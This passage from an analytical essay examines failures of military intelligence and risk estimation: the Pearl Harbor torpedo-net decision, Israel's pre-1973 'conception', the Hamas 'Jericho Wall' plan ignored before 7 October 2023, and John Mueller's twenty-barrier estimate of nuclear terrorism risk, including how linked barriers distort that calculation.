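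Reconsidering might not have changed the decision against nets. The harbour was still crowded and there was still no light net, and those were good reasons whatever a torpedo could do. But the case for nets had become stronger. Congestion is a sufficient reason to do without nets when shallow water offers good protection, but when it doesn't, the inconvenience may be worth accepting for a few battleship berths, and a light net becomes much more urgent. The admirals could also have asked for a study of foreign torpedoes, which would have cost far less than any net. Because of the selection problem, we cannot tell from this case how often similar judgements turn out to be right.

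### How much the torpedo judgement explains

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is mainly about why the attack came as a surprise. She distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or contradictory evidence around them. She argued that American officials had many signals but could easily pick them out only afterwards. Before the attack, each signal could also mean something else, and people tended to favour the meaning that fitted their expectations.

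The Navy Court's findings contain several examples. On 27 November Washington sent Kimmel a message that began "war warning" and named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as targets. Kimmel and his advisers knew that Japan could make a long-range surprise attack, but reasoned that it would not make the mistake of uniting Americans against it. On the morning of the attack, a radar station reported a large flight of aircraft 132 miles away. The trainee officer who took the call had heard that American bombers were due from California, and did nothing. A destroyer also reported a submarine about half an hour before the attack. According to Navy Secretary Frank Knox's report, printed by the U.S. Congress Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack, Bloch thought this might be the start of something but dismissed the idea because there had been similar reports before.

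The torpedo judgement fits Wohlstetter's account only in part. Ingersoll's letter was ambiguous, like the signals she describes, but his office sent it directly to the officers responsible, so they did not have to pick it out of a pile of intercepted cables. The navy had also already considered this form of attack. In January 1941 Knox ranked torpedo planes second among the dangers to Pearl Harbor, behind bombing from the air, and asked the army for more fighters, more anti-aircraft guns and a warning system.

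Even if the navy had judged the torpedo threat correctly, it would not have known that the carriers were coming. The Navy Court calculated that searching the full circle around Oahu every day to a distance of 700 miles would take 180 to 270 patrol aircraft, allowing for rest and repairs. Kimmel had 69, plus six suitable army bombers, and had decided against routine long-range searches. Admiral Ernest King, who reviewed the findings as wartime head of the navy, thought Kimmel could at least have covered the most dangerous sectors. That objection is fair, but Richardson had considered the south-west the most likely direction, and the Japanese came from the north, so a partial search on his pattern would probably have missed them.

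King also thought that the Americans had "seriously underestimated" Japanese torpedoes, and that both services at Pearl Harbor wrongly felt immune from attack. More senior officials have since been blamed too. The *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (Dorn, 1995) concluded that the blame should not fall solely on Kimmel and his army counterpart, General Walter Short.

So the judgement about depth explains much of the damage to the ships, but little of the surprise and even less of the loss of life. The U.S. Navy's *USS Downes, Report of Pearl Harbor Attack* describes torpedo planes striking the battleships first and high-level bombers following within minutes. A torpedo net would not have saved the 1,177 men who died on the *Arizona*, almost half of the Americans killed that day, because a bomb destroyed the ship.

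Nets might not have saved all the other ships either. Stark noted that the British had apparently dropped their torpedoes inside the Italian nets at Taranto. Japanese agents could watch Pearl Harbor from the surrounding hills and would probably have reported any nets. The torpedo planes could carry armour-piercing bombs instead, so Japan could have switched some of them to bombing before the fleet sailed.

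## Egypt's missing bombers and missiles in 1973

The American admirals of 1941 knew little about Japanese torpedoes and relied on figures for their own. Israeli military intelligence knew much more about Egypt in 1973. Its list of what Egypt needed before going to war came largely from Egyptian documents and a source close to the president. Egypt and Syria still surprised Israel when they attacked on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, which fell on 6 October. The war killed 2,688 Israeli soldiers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*.

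Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in the Six-Day War of 1967. Since then, the Egyptian army had faced a line of Israeli forts across the Suez Canal. Israel's army consisted mainly of reservists, and its war plans assumed at least 48 hours' warning to call them up.

### "The conception"

Israeli military intelligence relied on a working assumption that Israelis came to call "the conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise, it held that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its airfields, and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) identifies the equipment Egypt supposedly needed as long-range fighter planes to destroy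 the Israeli air force and Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking deep into Egypt.

*Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (Oren, 2023) traces this list to Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser. Marwan had access to the inner circle of Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, and spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. According to a Mossad book described in The Jerusalem Post's *Egypt wanted a limited war, Mossad reveals in declassified Yom Kippur docs*, Egypt's leaders themselves believed until late 1972 that they could not fight without advanced attack aircraft and long-range missiles.

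The assumption was reasonable when Israel adopted it, because only the Soviet Union was likely to supply such large equipment and Israel could check deliveries against the list. Analysts expected the aircraft in 1974 or 1975. Events also repeatedly seemed to confirm the assumption. Sadat had promised war by the end of 1971 and had not fought. In May 1973 Egyptian and Syrian forces massed near the borders, and General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, predicted that the crisis would pass. The army's chief of staff, General David Elazar, ordered a partial mobilisation anyway. No attack came, and critics called the mobilisation costly and unnecessary, as the Israeli colonel Moni Chorev recounts in *Surprise Attack: The Case of the Yom-Kippur War* (1996).

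Those quiet years were weak evidence that Egypt was waiting for bombers, because Sadat might instead have been consolidating his power and waiting for a better moment.

The Jerusalem Post reports that by the end of 1972 Marwan had told the Mossad that the Egyptians were "leaning toward going to war even without the weapons". Military intelligence kept using the original list of weapons even though Marwan, who had supplied it, was now reporting that it no longer applied.

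### A smaller war

Sadat had concluded that he could not recover Sinai by diplomacy without some military success, because the United States would see no reason to press Israel while Egypt was the defeated party. CNA (2013), an American research organisation that reviewed the war's history, cites the journalist Arnaud de Borchgrave, who interviewed Sadat in March 1973 and recalled that Sadat expected something like the Tet Offensive in Vietnam, a military defeat that became a political victory.

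A war for that purpose could be small. Marwan described the plan to the head of the Mossad in London on the night before the attack, and Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* gives a translation of the report. The Egyptians would bridge the canal, seize a strip about 10 kilometres deep and try to hold it, without at first advancing to the mountain passes further east. Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles would protect the crossing from Israeli aircraft.

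This plan made the bombers unnecessary. To drive across Sinai, Egypt's army would have needed to stop Israeli aircraft from attacking it all the way, and the obvious method was to destroy the aircraft on their airfields. Because the army meant to stay beside the canal, it needed to keep them away only from there. Missile batteries on the ground could do that, and by the early 1970s Egypt and Syria had the densest networks of them in the world. Infantry with portable anti-tank missiles could then hold off Israel's tanks.

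Israel had already seen ground-based missiles limit its air force. According to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Direct Military Intervention in the Middle East* (1973), the Soviet Union sent about 40 missile battalions and 60 aircraft to defend Egypt in 1970, and they inhibited Israeli operations in Egyptian airspace. Israel also knew that the Arab armies had received the newer anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles. Chorev writes that it did not foresee how the armies would use these missiles or how well they would work in combat.

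On 14 October Sadat, under pressure to help Syria, ordered his army to advance from the canal towards the passes. The troops left most of their missile cover behind, and Israel destroyed almost 250 of their tanks while losing no more than 40 of its own. So the analysts had been roughly right that Egypt needed more protection from the Israeli air force for a campaign deep into Sinai, but they had listed the prerequisites for a larger war than the one Sadat meant to start.

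### Were the Scuds ready?

The records from 1973 only partly support a simpler explanation for the failure, that Egypt had obtained its missiles without Israel noticing.

Some Scud equipment probably reached Egypt before the war. CIA's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons in Egypt?* (1973), a 30 October memorandum, confirmed Scud equipment at two places around Cairo and said the missiles could have left the Soviet Union as early as July. Three days later, CIA (1973) again said the system might have arrived before the fighting, but did not know how many missiles there were. But CIA's *Soviet Military Resupply Activities in the Middle East* (1973), a December report, found that some of the equipment appeared to have come in the airlift that began on 10 October.

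The missiles were not usable as soon as they arrived. Marwan said on 5 October that Egypt's new medium-range surface-to-surface missiles, almost certainly the Scuds, were "not operational yet" and would not take part in the attack. Two weeks later the CIA still had no evidence that Egyptians had trained to operate them. Who controlled them is also uncertain. According to the memorandum of 30 October, Egypt probably did, but the book chapter *We Will be Two Ismails* maintains that they came with Soviet operators. Egypt fired two or three on 22 October, shortly before the war ended.

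Egypt probably had some Scuds on 6 October but could not yet use them. Oren reports that Israeli analysts had argued over the missiles and decided that the Egyptian army probably did not have them available, which he calls a mistake. He is right if "available" means delivered, but if it means ready to fire, Marwan's report supports the analysts, and Egypt went to war without either weapon on the list.

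The missiles would have made little difference to the battle at the canal. The CIA estimated that half of them would land more than about 600 metres from their target. Their value lay in threatening cities, and Sadat had a partial substitute. Marwan said that if Israel bombed deep inside Egypt, bombers would approach from the sea and launch missiles at Tel Aviv.

### How analysts explained the warnings away

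In the last week before the war, Israeli intelligence had plenty of evidence of a coming attack. Egypt and Syria had deployed more troops along the fronts than ever before. Egypt announced an exercise starting on 1 October, and some Israeli officers recalled that the Soviet Union had used an exercise as cover for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. Soviet families were leaving both countries. Zeira told the General Staff that 11 Soviet transport planes had landed there and that he did not know why, according to minutes reported by Israel National News.

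Military intelligence believed Egypt's claim that its deployment was an exercise. Zeira later testified that an officer seeing such a build-up for the fourth time would treat it as a drill, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. This was a sensible explanation of the troop movements, because rehearsing a canal crossing requires much of the same preparation as a real one. But it was a poor explanation of why Soviet families would leave, and the commission's chairman later criticised Zeira for not fully disclosing what he knew about their departure.

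The Syrian tanks massed below the Golan Heights should have been a separate warning. But under the conception, Syria would not fight without Egypt, and Egypt would not fight without the bombers it lacked, so analysts concluded that the Syrian army was preparing to defend itself.

The intelligence review of 5 October listed the signs of war at length, then stated that Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed and that the probability of renewed fighting was therefore low. By then, five of the six senior analysts working on Egypt and Syria had concluded that war was certain or highly likely, but the officials who read the review did not know this.

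A strong belief that an enemy lacks the means to attack is hard to correct because it sets the starting probability of an attack so low. Suppose one analyst gives an attack this week a 1 per cent chance, then sees a deployment that is ten times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. The probability rises to about 9 per cent, which might justify calling up some reserves. Another analyst, sure that the enemy lacks the means, starts at one in 10,000, and the same deployment raises that figure only to about one in 1,000. The second analyst's error is in the starting figure, so he or she can handle the new evidence correctly and still call the probability low.

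### The Agranat Commission

The commission published its first findings in April 1974. It found that Zeira and his research department had misread the warnings because of "obdurate adherence" to the conception, which it considered obsolete by the time of the war.

Zeira had assured the army that he could always warn it of a full-scale war early enough for an orderly call-up, and the army had built its defence plans on this promise. The commission also found no grounds for such an absolute assurance. Even in the pre-war discussions that Ynet describes, Elazar said that if Egypt and Syria meant to attack together, "we will still be forewarned".

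The warning came from Marwan. At about 4.30 on the morning of 6 October, Zeira reported that war would begin at 18.00. It began at about 14.00, so Israel had nine and a half hours instead of the 48 it had planned for. About 600 reservists were holding the 195-kilometre line of forts along the canal. By the next day Egypt had moved about 90,000 men and 850 tanks across. The army had no detailed plan for stopping simultaneous attacks on both fronts with its regular troops alone, because it had never expected to need one.

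The commission recommended removing Zeira, his head of research and Elazar. It thought Elazar should have asked for a partial mobilisation at the start of the week, whatever the enemy intended. It cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, of direct personal responsibility and praised the prime minister, Golda Meir, for ordering full mobilisation on the last morning. It also criticised the government's reliance on a single body, military intelligence, to assess intelligence.

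### Other explanations

According to a summary in the Wilson Quarterly, the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph puts more weight on a listening system known as the "special means of collection". The system remains classified, but one source described battery-powered devices attached to telephone and cable lines buried outside Cairo. The devices could reportedly pick up conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. Meir and Dayan believed the system would alert them to any Arab move.

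After one device fell into Egyptian hands a few months before the war, officials restricted the use of the others, and only Zeira could authorise switching them on. Officers repeatedly asked him to do so in the last week before the war, but he refused until the morning of 6 October. Dayan and Elazar were reassured because they thought the devices were on and had picked up nothing important.

Bar-Joseph's account helps explain why senior people who were worried did not act, and it is compatible with the commission's. The commission criticised Zeira for not taking "additional measures that were at his disposal", which may refer to these devices. A firm belief that Egypt would not attack would also have made using them seem not worth the risk of exposure.

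Oren disagrees with the commission more fundamentally. He argues that working assumptions are unavoidable and that these came from good intelligence. Their users failed to keep them up to date and did not allow for the possibility that Sadat was desperate enough to fight before his weapons arrived. But Oren thinks the worse mistake was believing that Israel's regular army could stop any attack by itself. About 36 hours before the war, he writes, Israel's leaders suspected that an attack might be coming and set aside the "low probability" estimate. They put the regular forces on alert but did not call up the reserves. He also blames Meir's unwillingness to offer Egypt enough in negotiations, which lay outside the commission's terms of reference.

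CNA reports that the historian Yigal Kipnis goes further and doubts that the intelligence failure had much effect on Meir and Dayan. They expected to win any war, did not want to alarm voters just before an election, and had promised the United States not to strike first.

Oren is persuasive about overconfidence, since an army that expects to win easily has less reason to pay for a call-up. Kipnis's claim is harder to reconcile with the events of the last morning. *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* (Israel State Archives, 2023) describes how Marwan's report changed the estimate from "low probability" to near certainty and led the army to begin calling up reserves. The election and the promise to Washington still applied that morning but did not prevent the call-up, so a firm warning two days earlier would probably have brought an earlier mobilisation.

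### A better use of the list

Israel could have kept the list and checked it against each of Sadat's possible aims. Egypt lacked a way to deal with the Israeli air force far from the canal, which it needed to retake Sinai. Crossing the canal and defending the far bank required bridges, anti-aircraft missiles, anti-tank weapons and surprise. Egypt had the equipment for this by the summer of 1973.

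The second list, for the smaller war, would have corrected the error but been much less useful for prediction. The original list gave Israel a date to start worrying, 1974 or 1975. The second would have shown that Egypt could attack in any month, leaving analysts to guess at Sadat's intentions. Imagining the smaller war also doesn't guarantee a correct forecast. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* records that American analysts had considered that Sadat might start a war he knew he would lose, and still judged that he would not attack.

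Richard Betts has argued since the 1970s that nobody can eliminate intelligence failures, partly because the usual remedies create problems of their own. An agency that warns more readily will miss fewer attacks, but it will also raise more false alarms, and leaders will learn to ignore it. Marwan's warnings to Israel in 1972 and early 1973 were not followed by attacks, and according to Bar-Joseph, as cited by Chorev, Zeira became preoccupied with avoiding another expensive alert like the one in May. Inquiries do not remove the problem either. Israeli officers studied the Agranat report for decades, and Hamas still surprised them in 2023.

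Chorev proposes that a country as exposed as Israel should treat an enemy's capability as sufficient reason for a warning. Applied strictly, this would have meant calling up reservists for every large Egyptian exercise, which the economy could not have sustained for long. If Betts is right, it is more practical to assume that the estimate will sometimes be wrong and to limit the harm when it is. In 1973 that could have meant reviewing the conception when Marwan reported the change in Egyptian thinking, switching on the listening devices when the exercise began, and telling ministers that most of the senior analysts disagreed with the official estimate. It would also have meant planning for the regular army to hold both fronts until the reserves arrived.

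## The Hamas attack plan that was judged too ambitious

On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked southern Israel from the Gaza Strip, which it had governed since 2007. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took around 250 hostages. According to the Israeli army's count, reported in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*, some 5,500 attackers came through 114 breaches in the border fence, under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for this kind of attack more than a year earlier.

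### The plan and who saw it

The Hamas plan ran to about 40 pages, and Israeli officials code-named it "Jericho Wall". The Jerusalem Post's *Israel had detailed Hamas attack plans a year ago, dismissed them* summarises the New York Times report that made the plan public. Drones would attack the border surveillance system under a barrage of rockets, and gunmen would then cross on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. The plan listed the positions and sizes of Israeli forces in the area, and one objective was to overrun the army base at Re'im. According to Israel National News, it called for 4,000 attackers, some of whom would push on to cities further inside Israel.

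Press reports in 2023 said that Israel had learned of the plan in 2022, but later inquiries found earlier versions. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, concluded in its own investigation that Israel had learned of the plan as early as 2018 and that the agency had not considered it a realistic threat. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* describes the 2018 material as conceptual and says that it came to the attention of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Military intelligence obtained the detailed version in May 2022.

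That month the head of military intelligence and the general in charge of Southern Command, which covers Gaza, both saw the new version. But some senior officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the attack did not know that Israel had found the core of it in 2018. Herzi Halevi, who became the army's chief of staff in January 2023, has said he first heard of "Jericho Wall" after the war began, although he had earlier headed both military intelligence and Southern Command.

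### The warning of July 2023

The army's Gaza Division, which guards the border, assessed the 2022 document and recognised a plan for a raid "unprecedented in its scope", but called the plan a "compass" showing where Hamas hoped to go. *Israeli officials ‘dismissed Hamas attack plan as too ambitious’* (Watling, 2023) reports that the division also suggested Hamas was incapable of carrying out the whole mission, and said it could not yet tell whether Hamas had fully accepted the plan.

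In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, reported that Hamas had spent a day rehearsing an attack very similar to the one in the plan. The trainees had practised shooting down Israeli aircraft, occupying a kibbutz and overrunning a military base. They had also used the Quran verse that appeared at the top of the plan. The analyst, whom the army identifies only as V., warned that Hamas was building the capacity to carry it out.

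The division's intelligence officer called the scenario "totally imaginative" and proposed to "wait patiently". V. wrote back that this was "a plan designed to start a war", not a raid on a village. Some colleagues supported her, and one recalled that a scenario in 1973 had also seemed imaginary.

By the end of September V. had become more alarmed and contacted the division again. The intelligence officer thought a raid unlikely and put off the discussion until after the holiday of Sukkot, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. Hamas attacked on the festival that ends the holiday. Israel National News' *Bore command responsibility* reports that the army dismissed the officer in September 2026, after he disputed before a military committee how much responsibility he bore. The following month the new chief of staff,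 Eyal Zamir, gave V. a certificate of appreciation.

### "Could not" and "did not want to"

Much of the coverage says that Israel "dismissed" the plan, without separating the judgement that Hamas could not carry out such an attack from the judgement that it did not want to.

The army's inquiries found that Israel had been wrong on both points, but they gave more weight to the mistake about intent. The military's English summary, quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), blamed the assumption that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war". Officers thought the group cared more about governing Gaza. According to the summary, this misunderstanding allowed them to underestimate Hamas's capabilities as well as its intentions.

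Lappin reports in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* that a panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, then reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. In findings released in November 2025, the panel listed six causes, with a mistaken perception of the threat first and a "lack of engagement" with Jericho Wall third. It stressed that the army had not been short of information.

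Critics complained that Turgeman's panel had not investigated how the plan was handled. In December 2025 Zamir assigned this to a second panel, led by another retired general, Roni Numa. It had not published its conclusions by 5 October 2026, when Oren Solomon, a former leader of one of the army's investigation teams, complained about the delay on the radio. Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה* quotes him as saying that some of the findings concern Zamir himself, who headed Southern Command when an early version of the plan came in. Nobody outside the army can check this until the panel publishes its findings.

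Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس* is the best available indication of the panel's view. It relays an Israeli broadcaster's account of the panel's preliminary findings from July 2026. In this account, too, the error about intent came first. Israeli intelligence believed that Hamas was deterred, and continued to believe it under three chiefs of staff despite steady evidence against it.

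In practice the two judgements supported each other. According to testimony given to Numa's panel, most senior officers who discussed the plan saw it as a "force-building framework", a description of the force that Hamas would like to have one day. This reading implied both that Hamas was not yet able to attack and that it had not decided to, so an officer who began to doubt one judgement could still be reassured by the other.

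But the capability estimate also did damage. Southern Command's worst-case scenarios assumed a surprise attack with no intelligence warning, so they did not depend on reading Hamas's intentions correctly. The most extreme had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. Israel National News reports that in November 2022 the army assumed an attack by up to two companies and about 70 men, whereas some 5,600 took part on the day. That total covers the whole day, so comparing the two figures overstates the error in estimating the first wave. Even so, a commander who distrusted claims that Hamas had peaceful intentions, and planned for a surprise, would have planned for about one-eightieth of the attackers who came.

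### A barrier that depended on its sensors

Israel had built an underground barrier along the border to stop tunnels. According to Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, Raad Saad, a senior Hamas commander, developed the Jericho Wall plan in response. His men would cross above ground instead.

The army's Southern Command devoted one page of a roughly 60-page document from November 2022 to a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid".

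A worst case of eight crossing points is reasonable if the fence works, because cameras show each group approaching, remotely operated guns fire on it, and troops drive to the spot. *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*, in the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle, prints conclusions acknowledging that the army believed the fence and the troops behind it could hold. Hamas designed the attack to disable the cameras and guns first, with explosive drones that cost very little compared with the system they disabled. It had also used mass protests along the border as cover for placing explosives on the fence.

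Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army report reveals years of misreading Hamas* reports that Hamas had more than 60 attack routes. Suppose, using invented odds, that 60 groups approach the fence and each has a one-in-ten chance of getting through while the sensors work. About six succeed, which is close to Southern Command's worst case. If the sensors are blind and the chance rises to eight in ten, 48 succeed. It was therefore dangerous to assume that the barrier's effectiveness was fixed. The outcomes of the crossings were linked, because blinding the sensors took few resources and improved every group's odds at once.

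Hamas already had enough men for the plan, which called for 4,000 attackers. A 2016 memo from Israel's defence ministry, described by The Jerusalem Post, put Hamas's force at 27,000 and said the group aimed to reach 40,000 by 2020. The memo also listed purchases of drones and GPS jammers, and warned of an invasion in which Hamas would take hostages.

Hamas still needed a way to blind the border defences and open the fence, and troops trained to exploit the gap. Turgeman's panel found that in the year before the attack, Hamas had improved its ability to attack observation systems and positions near the border with heavy barrages and explosive drones. It had also strengthened the engineering units that could breach the barrier. Israel saw these signs but did not fully address them.

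The Gaza Division also applied the wrong test when it doubted that Hamas could carry out the mission "in full." Even a quarter of the planned force would have been a thousand men, and the sector was prepared for 70.

### What a rehearsal shows

An exercise is weak evidence of intent, because armies regularly train for wars they never fight. So the division's intelligence officer had some reason to doubt that one day of training in July meant an attack was coming.

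The exercise is much stronger evidence of capability than of intent. A force that has practised overrunning a base is better at doing so, even if its commanders staged the exercise as a bluff or to keep bored men busy. "It's only a drill" is therefore a fair answer to the claim that Hamas is about to attack, but it doesn't rebut the claim that Hamas is becoming able to.

V. made the second claim explicitly in an email from around the end of September, quoted by IDA, an American defence research institute. She wrote that Hamas "already has forces that have practiced these outlines" and knew what to do when the order came. The plan required practised troops, among other things, and she was reporting that Hamas now had them. The officers who answered her were still discussing whether the scenario was realistic.

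An analyst can infer only so much from a rehearsal. Hamas could not test in Gaza whether its drones would hit the real cameras, or how quickly Israeli troops would respond. A clumsy rehearsal might even suggest that a force is not ready. Hamas's leaders seem to have worried about this themselves, since Ynetnews reports that they had meant to attack in 2022 and again at Passover in 2023, but postponed to better prepare their elite troops, the Nukhba.

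The Gaza Division may therefore have been partly right in 2022 that Hamas could not yet carry out the full plan. But an estimate like that needs a date and someone to revise it. The army's Operations Directorate discussed Jericho Wall only twice in 2022 and took no further measures, because no new intelligence had come in. The exercise in July 2023 was new intelligence of that kind.

In the weeks before the attack, Southern Command set up "red teams", groups whose job is to challenge accepted views, to question the belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement. At the end of September, the teams largely endorsed that belief. Answering that question did not require them to consider what would happen if the cameras on the fence stopped working.

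### Most plans stay on paper

The officers who set the plan aside had serious reasons for doing so. Armies and armed groups write many plans they never carry out, and a defender who reinforced the border for each one would soon run out of troops. The General Staff also faced an estimated 15,000 rockets in Gaza, thousands of which could reach Tel Aviv, and most of the intelligence effort went to that threat.

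Even Saad, who wrote the plan, opposed using it. According to Ynetnews, he argued that Israel's response would devastate Gaza and cause Hamas to collapse. His superiors, Yahya Sinwar and Mohammed Deif, disagreed and removed him from his post. Israeli analysts who thought that Hamas would be deterred were reasoning much as Saad did, so their view of its interests was not foolish, but they were wrong about who in Hamas would decide.

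The defence is strongest for a plan that exists only as a document. Suppose an agency holds 100 enemy plans and the enemy will carry out one of them. With no other information, the agency should give each plan a 1 per cent chance. Now suppose the enemy always rehearses the plan it is going to use, and also rehearses one in twenty of the others. About six plans will be rehearsed, so each rehearsed plan has about a one in six chance of being the real one. The true proportions are unknown, partly because abandoned plans leave so little trace, but rehearsal should still raise the chance, because training takes men, time and secrecy, while writing a plan takes very little.

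The plan's age should also have counted. Officers who thought the document was new in 2022 could not have known that Hamas had kept and improved the idea for years. People familiar with the Numa panel's discussions told Ynetnews that commanders who knew this might have requested more troops for the border, where only a few companies were on duty the morning of the attack. Adding a few more would have been a modest precaution against a one-in-six chance, or even a much smaller one.

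The army presented the lessons of its inquiries on 4 October 2026. Srugim's *הרמטכ"ל אייל זמיר* reports that it will now prepare for surprise attacks on several fronts even if warning and deterrence fail, and will base its readiness on what enemies can do instead of on estimates of what they intend. The army has more than doubled the forces on standby and in reserve in every sector. This is expensive, and the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said the army would have to grow, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026).

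The new rule addresses the error that the inquiries emphasised. On its own, it would have done little to protect the border in 2023, because an army that prepares for an enemy's capabilities still has to estimate them, and the estimate was about 70 men. The army has also decided to revise its reference scenarios every six months, which could have caught the mistake if the revisers had counted the July exercise as a change in Hamas's capabilities.

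## Nuclear terrorism and the twenty barriers

Hamas showed what it could do by attacking, but no terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear bomb, so no event has settled the dispute over nuclear terrorism. Specialists who accept most of the same facts disagree enormously about the odds. In 2004 Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, judged that a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years was more likely than not if governments carried on as they were. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), the political scientist John Mueller called the likelihood "vanishingly small".

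The feasibility arguments of 1940 and 1973 relied on one or two missing prerequisites, such as control of the air or long-range bombers. Mueller lists twenty barriers and argues that a group that might get past any one of them has almost no chance of getting past all twenty.

### Mueller's calculation

Mueller considers the route most experts think is most likely, in which a group obtains fissile material (the uranium or plutonium a bomb needs) from somebody else and builds a crude weapon itself. The group would have to find poorly guarded material and corrupt insiders, who would have to stay loyal and hand over the right material. It would have to move the material across borders, recruit skilled people, set up a workshop and build a device it could not test. Police, neighbours, relatives and rival criminals would have to notice nothing for months or years. Finally, the group would have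 to smuggle the device to its target, where it would have to work. More than half the barriers involve trust or secrecy.

If a group has the same chance p of passing each barrier, and passing one doesn't change its chance of passing the others, its chance of passing all twenty is p²⁰. Mueller first sets p at one in two, which he considers heavily biased in the terrorists' favour, and gets one in 1,048,576. At one in three, which he finds somewhat more realistic, the chance is one in 3,486,784,401.

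Mueller offers these figures as tentative and says readers who distrust such exercises can skip them. He also addresses the objection that terrorists could try many times. Even a hundred separate attempts, each with a one in two chance of passing each barrier, would have only about one chance in 10,000 of producing a single success. Mueller thinks hundreds of attempts unrealistic, though he can imagine a dozen or so, and he expects each failure to reveal a gap that defenders can close.

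Terrorists could instead steal a finished bomb or receive one from a friendly state. These routes have fewer barriers, but Mueller thinks the barrier to receiving a bomb from a state is enormous, because a government would have to trust terrorists with one of its most precious weapons and hope that nobody traced it. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, worries far more than Mueller about theft but agrees with him about gifts. In a chapter on nuclear alarmism published by the Cato Institute, Mueller quotes Bunn's view that a dictator is "highly unlikely" to hand such a weapon to people he cannot control.

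### When the barriers are linked

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the chance of passing a barrier given that the group has already passed all the earlier ones. A group that has stolen the material, bribed the right people and kept the secret for a year has shown that it is more competent or better connected than average, or that the police in that country are not very good, and any of these would also help it pass the next barrier.

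Small changes in p have very large effects over twenty barriers. The right-hand column below treats twelve attempts as independent of one another.

| Chance at each barrier | One attempt succeeds | At least one of twelve succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 290 million |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 87,000 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 1,250 | about 1% |
| 0.8 | about 1% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 79% |

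Nobody knows which row is right, but even a small chance that some groups belong in the bottom row matters more than the exact figure for the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 per cent of groups have a one-in-two chance of passing each barrier and 5 per cent have a nine-in-ten chance. The average chance of passing the first barrier is then 52 per cent, and an analyst who applied that average to all twenty barriers would get an overall chance of about one in 480,000. The correct figure for a group picked at random is about one in 160, nearly all of which comes from the capable 5 per cent. About 95 per cent of the groups that get past the first ten barriers are capable ones, so the average chance of passing each later barrier is much higher than 52 per cent.

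Mueller accepts that his barriers may not be strictly independent, but replies that improving the terrorists' odds a thousandfold, from one in 3.5 billion, would still leave them at one in 3.5 million. But a factor of a thousand may not be generous. If the ordinary groups in the example have a one-in-three chance at each barrier instead of one in two, multiplying the average chance across the twenty barriers understates the danger by a factor of about four million.

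Links between barriers can also hurt the attacker. Mueller notes that a group which recruits for loyalty will keep its secret better but may build a worse bomb, and one that recruits for skill runs the opposite risk. Spending more on bribes brings in more people who might talk. A group often cannot improve its chances at every barrier at once, which is a good reason to doubt that many groups belong in the bottom row.

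Michael Levi, another writer on nuclear terrorism whom Mueller quotes, argues that with so many steps, "terrorists must succeed at every stage, but the defense needs to succeed only once". No single defence has to be very good. Ten checks that each stop one group in five would together stop about nine groups in ten. Levi adds that these odds might deter a group from trying. If it failed, it could lose all its money and its members could lose their lives, whereas a drug smuggler can lose a third or more of his cargo and still make a profit.

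The defender's advantage also depends on the barriers being independent. Several of Mueller's barriers rely on someone noticing the theft, so that police hunt for the material and governments offer rewards for it. Allison (2009) objects in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* that in 18 documented trafficking cases involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium, nobody had reported the material missing before the authorities seized it. If nobody raises the alarm, at least four of the twenty barriers become easier to pass together, much as the Gaza fence became easier to cross once Hamas had disabled the cameras. If the chance of passing each of those four rises from one in two to nine in ten, the plot becomes about ten times as likely to succeed.

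Those 18 cases are also evidence that smugglers get caught without an alarm. They don't show how many thefts ended differently, since the records would not include a theft that nobody noticed and a sale that nobody intercepted. Mueller wants governments to keep reliable inventories so that they notice losses at once, which suggests that he does not take this part of the defence for granted.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

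Calculations of this kind can go wrong through what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, calls the "multiple stage fallacy". The entry of that name in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia, illustrates it with an American election. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's method, he had a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75 per cent, and he won it.

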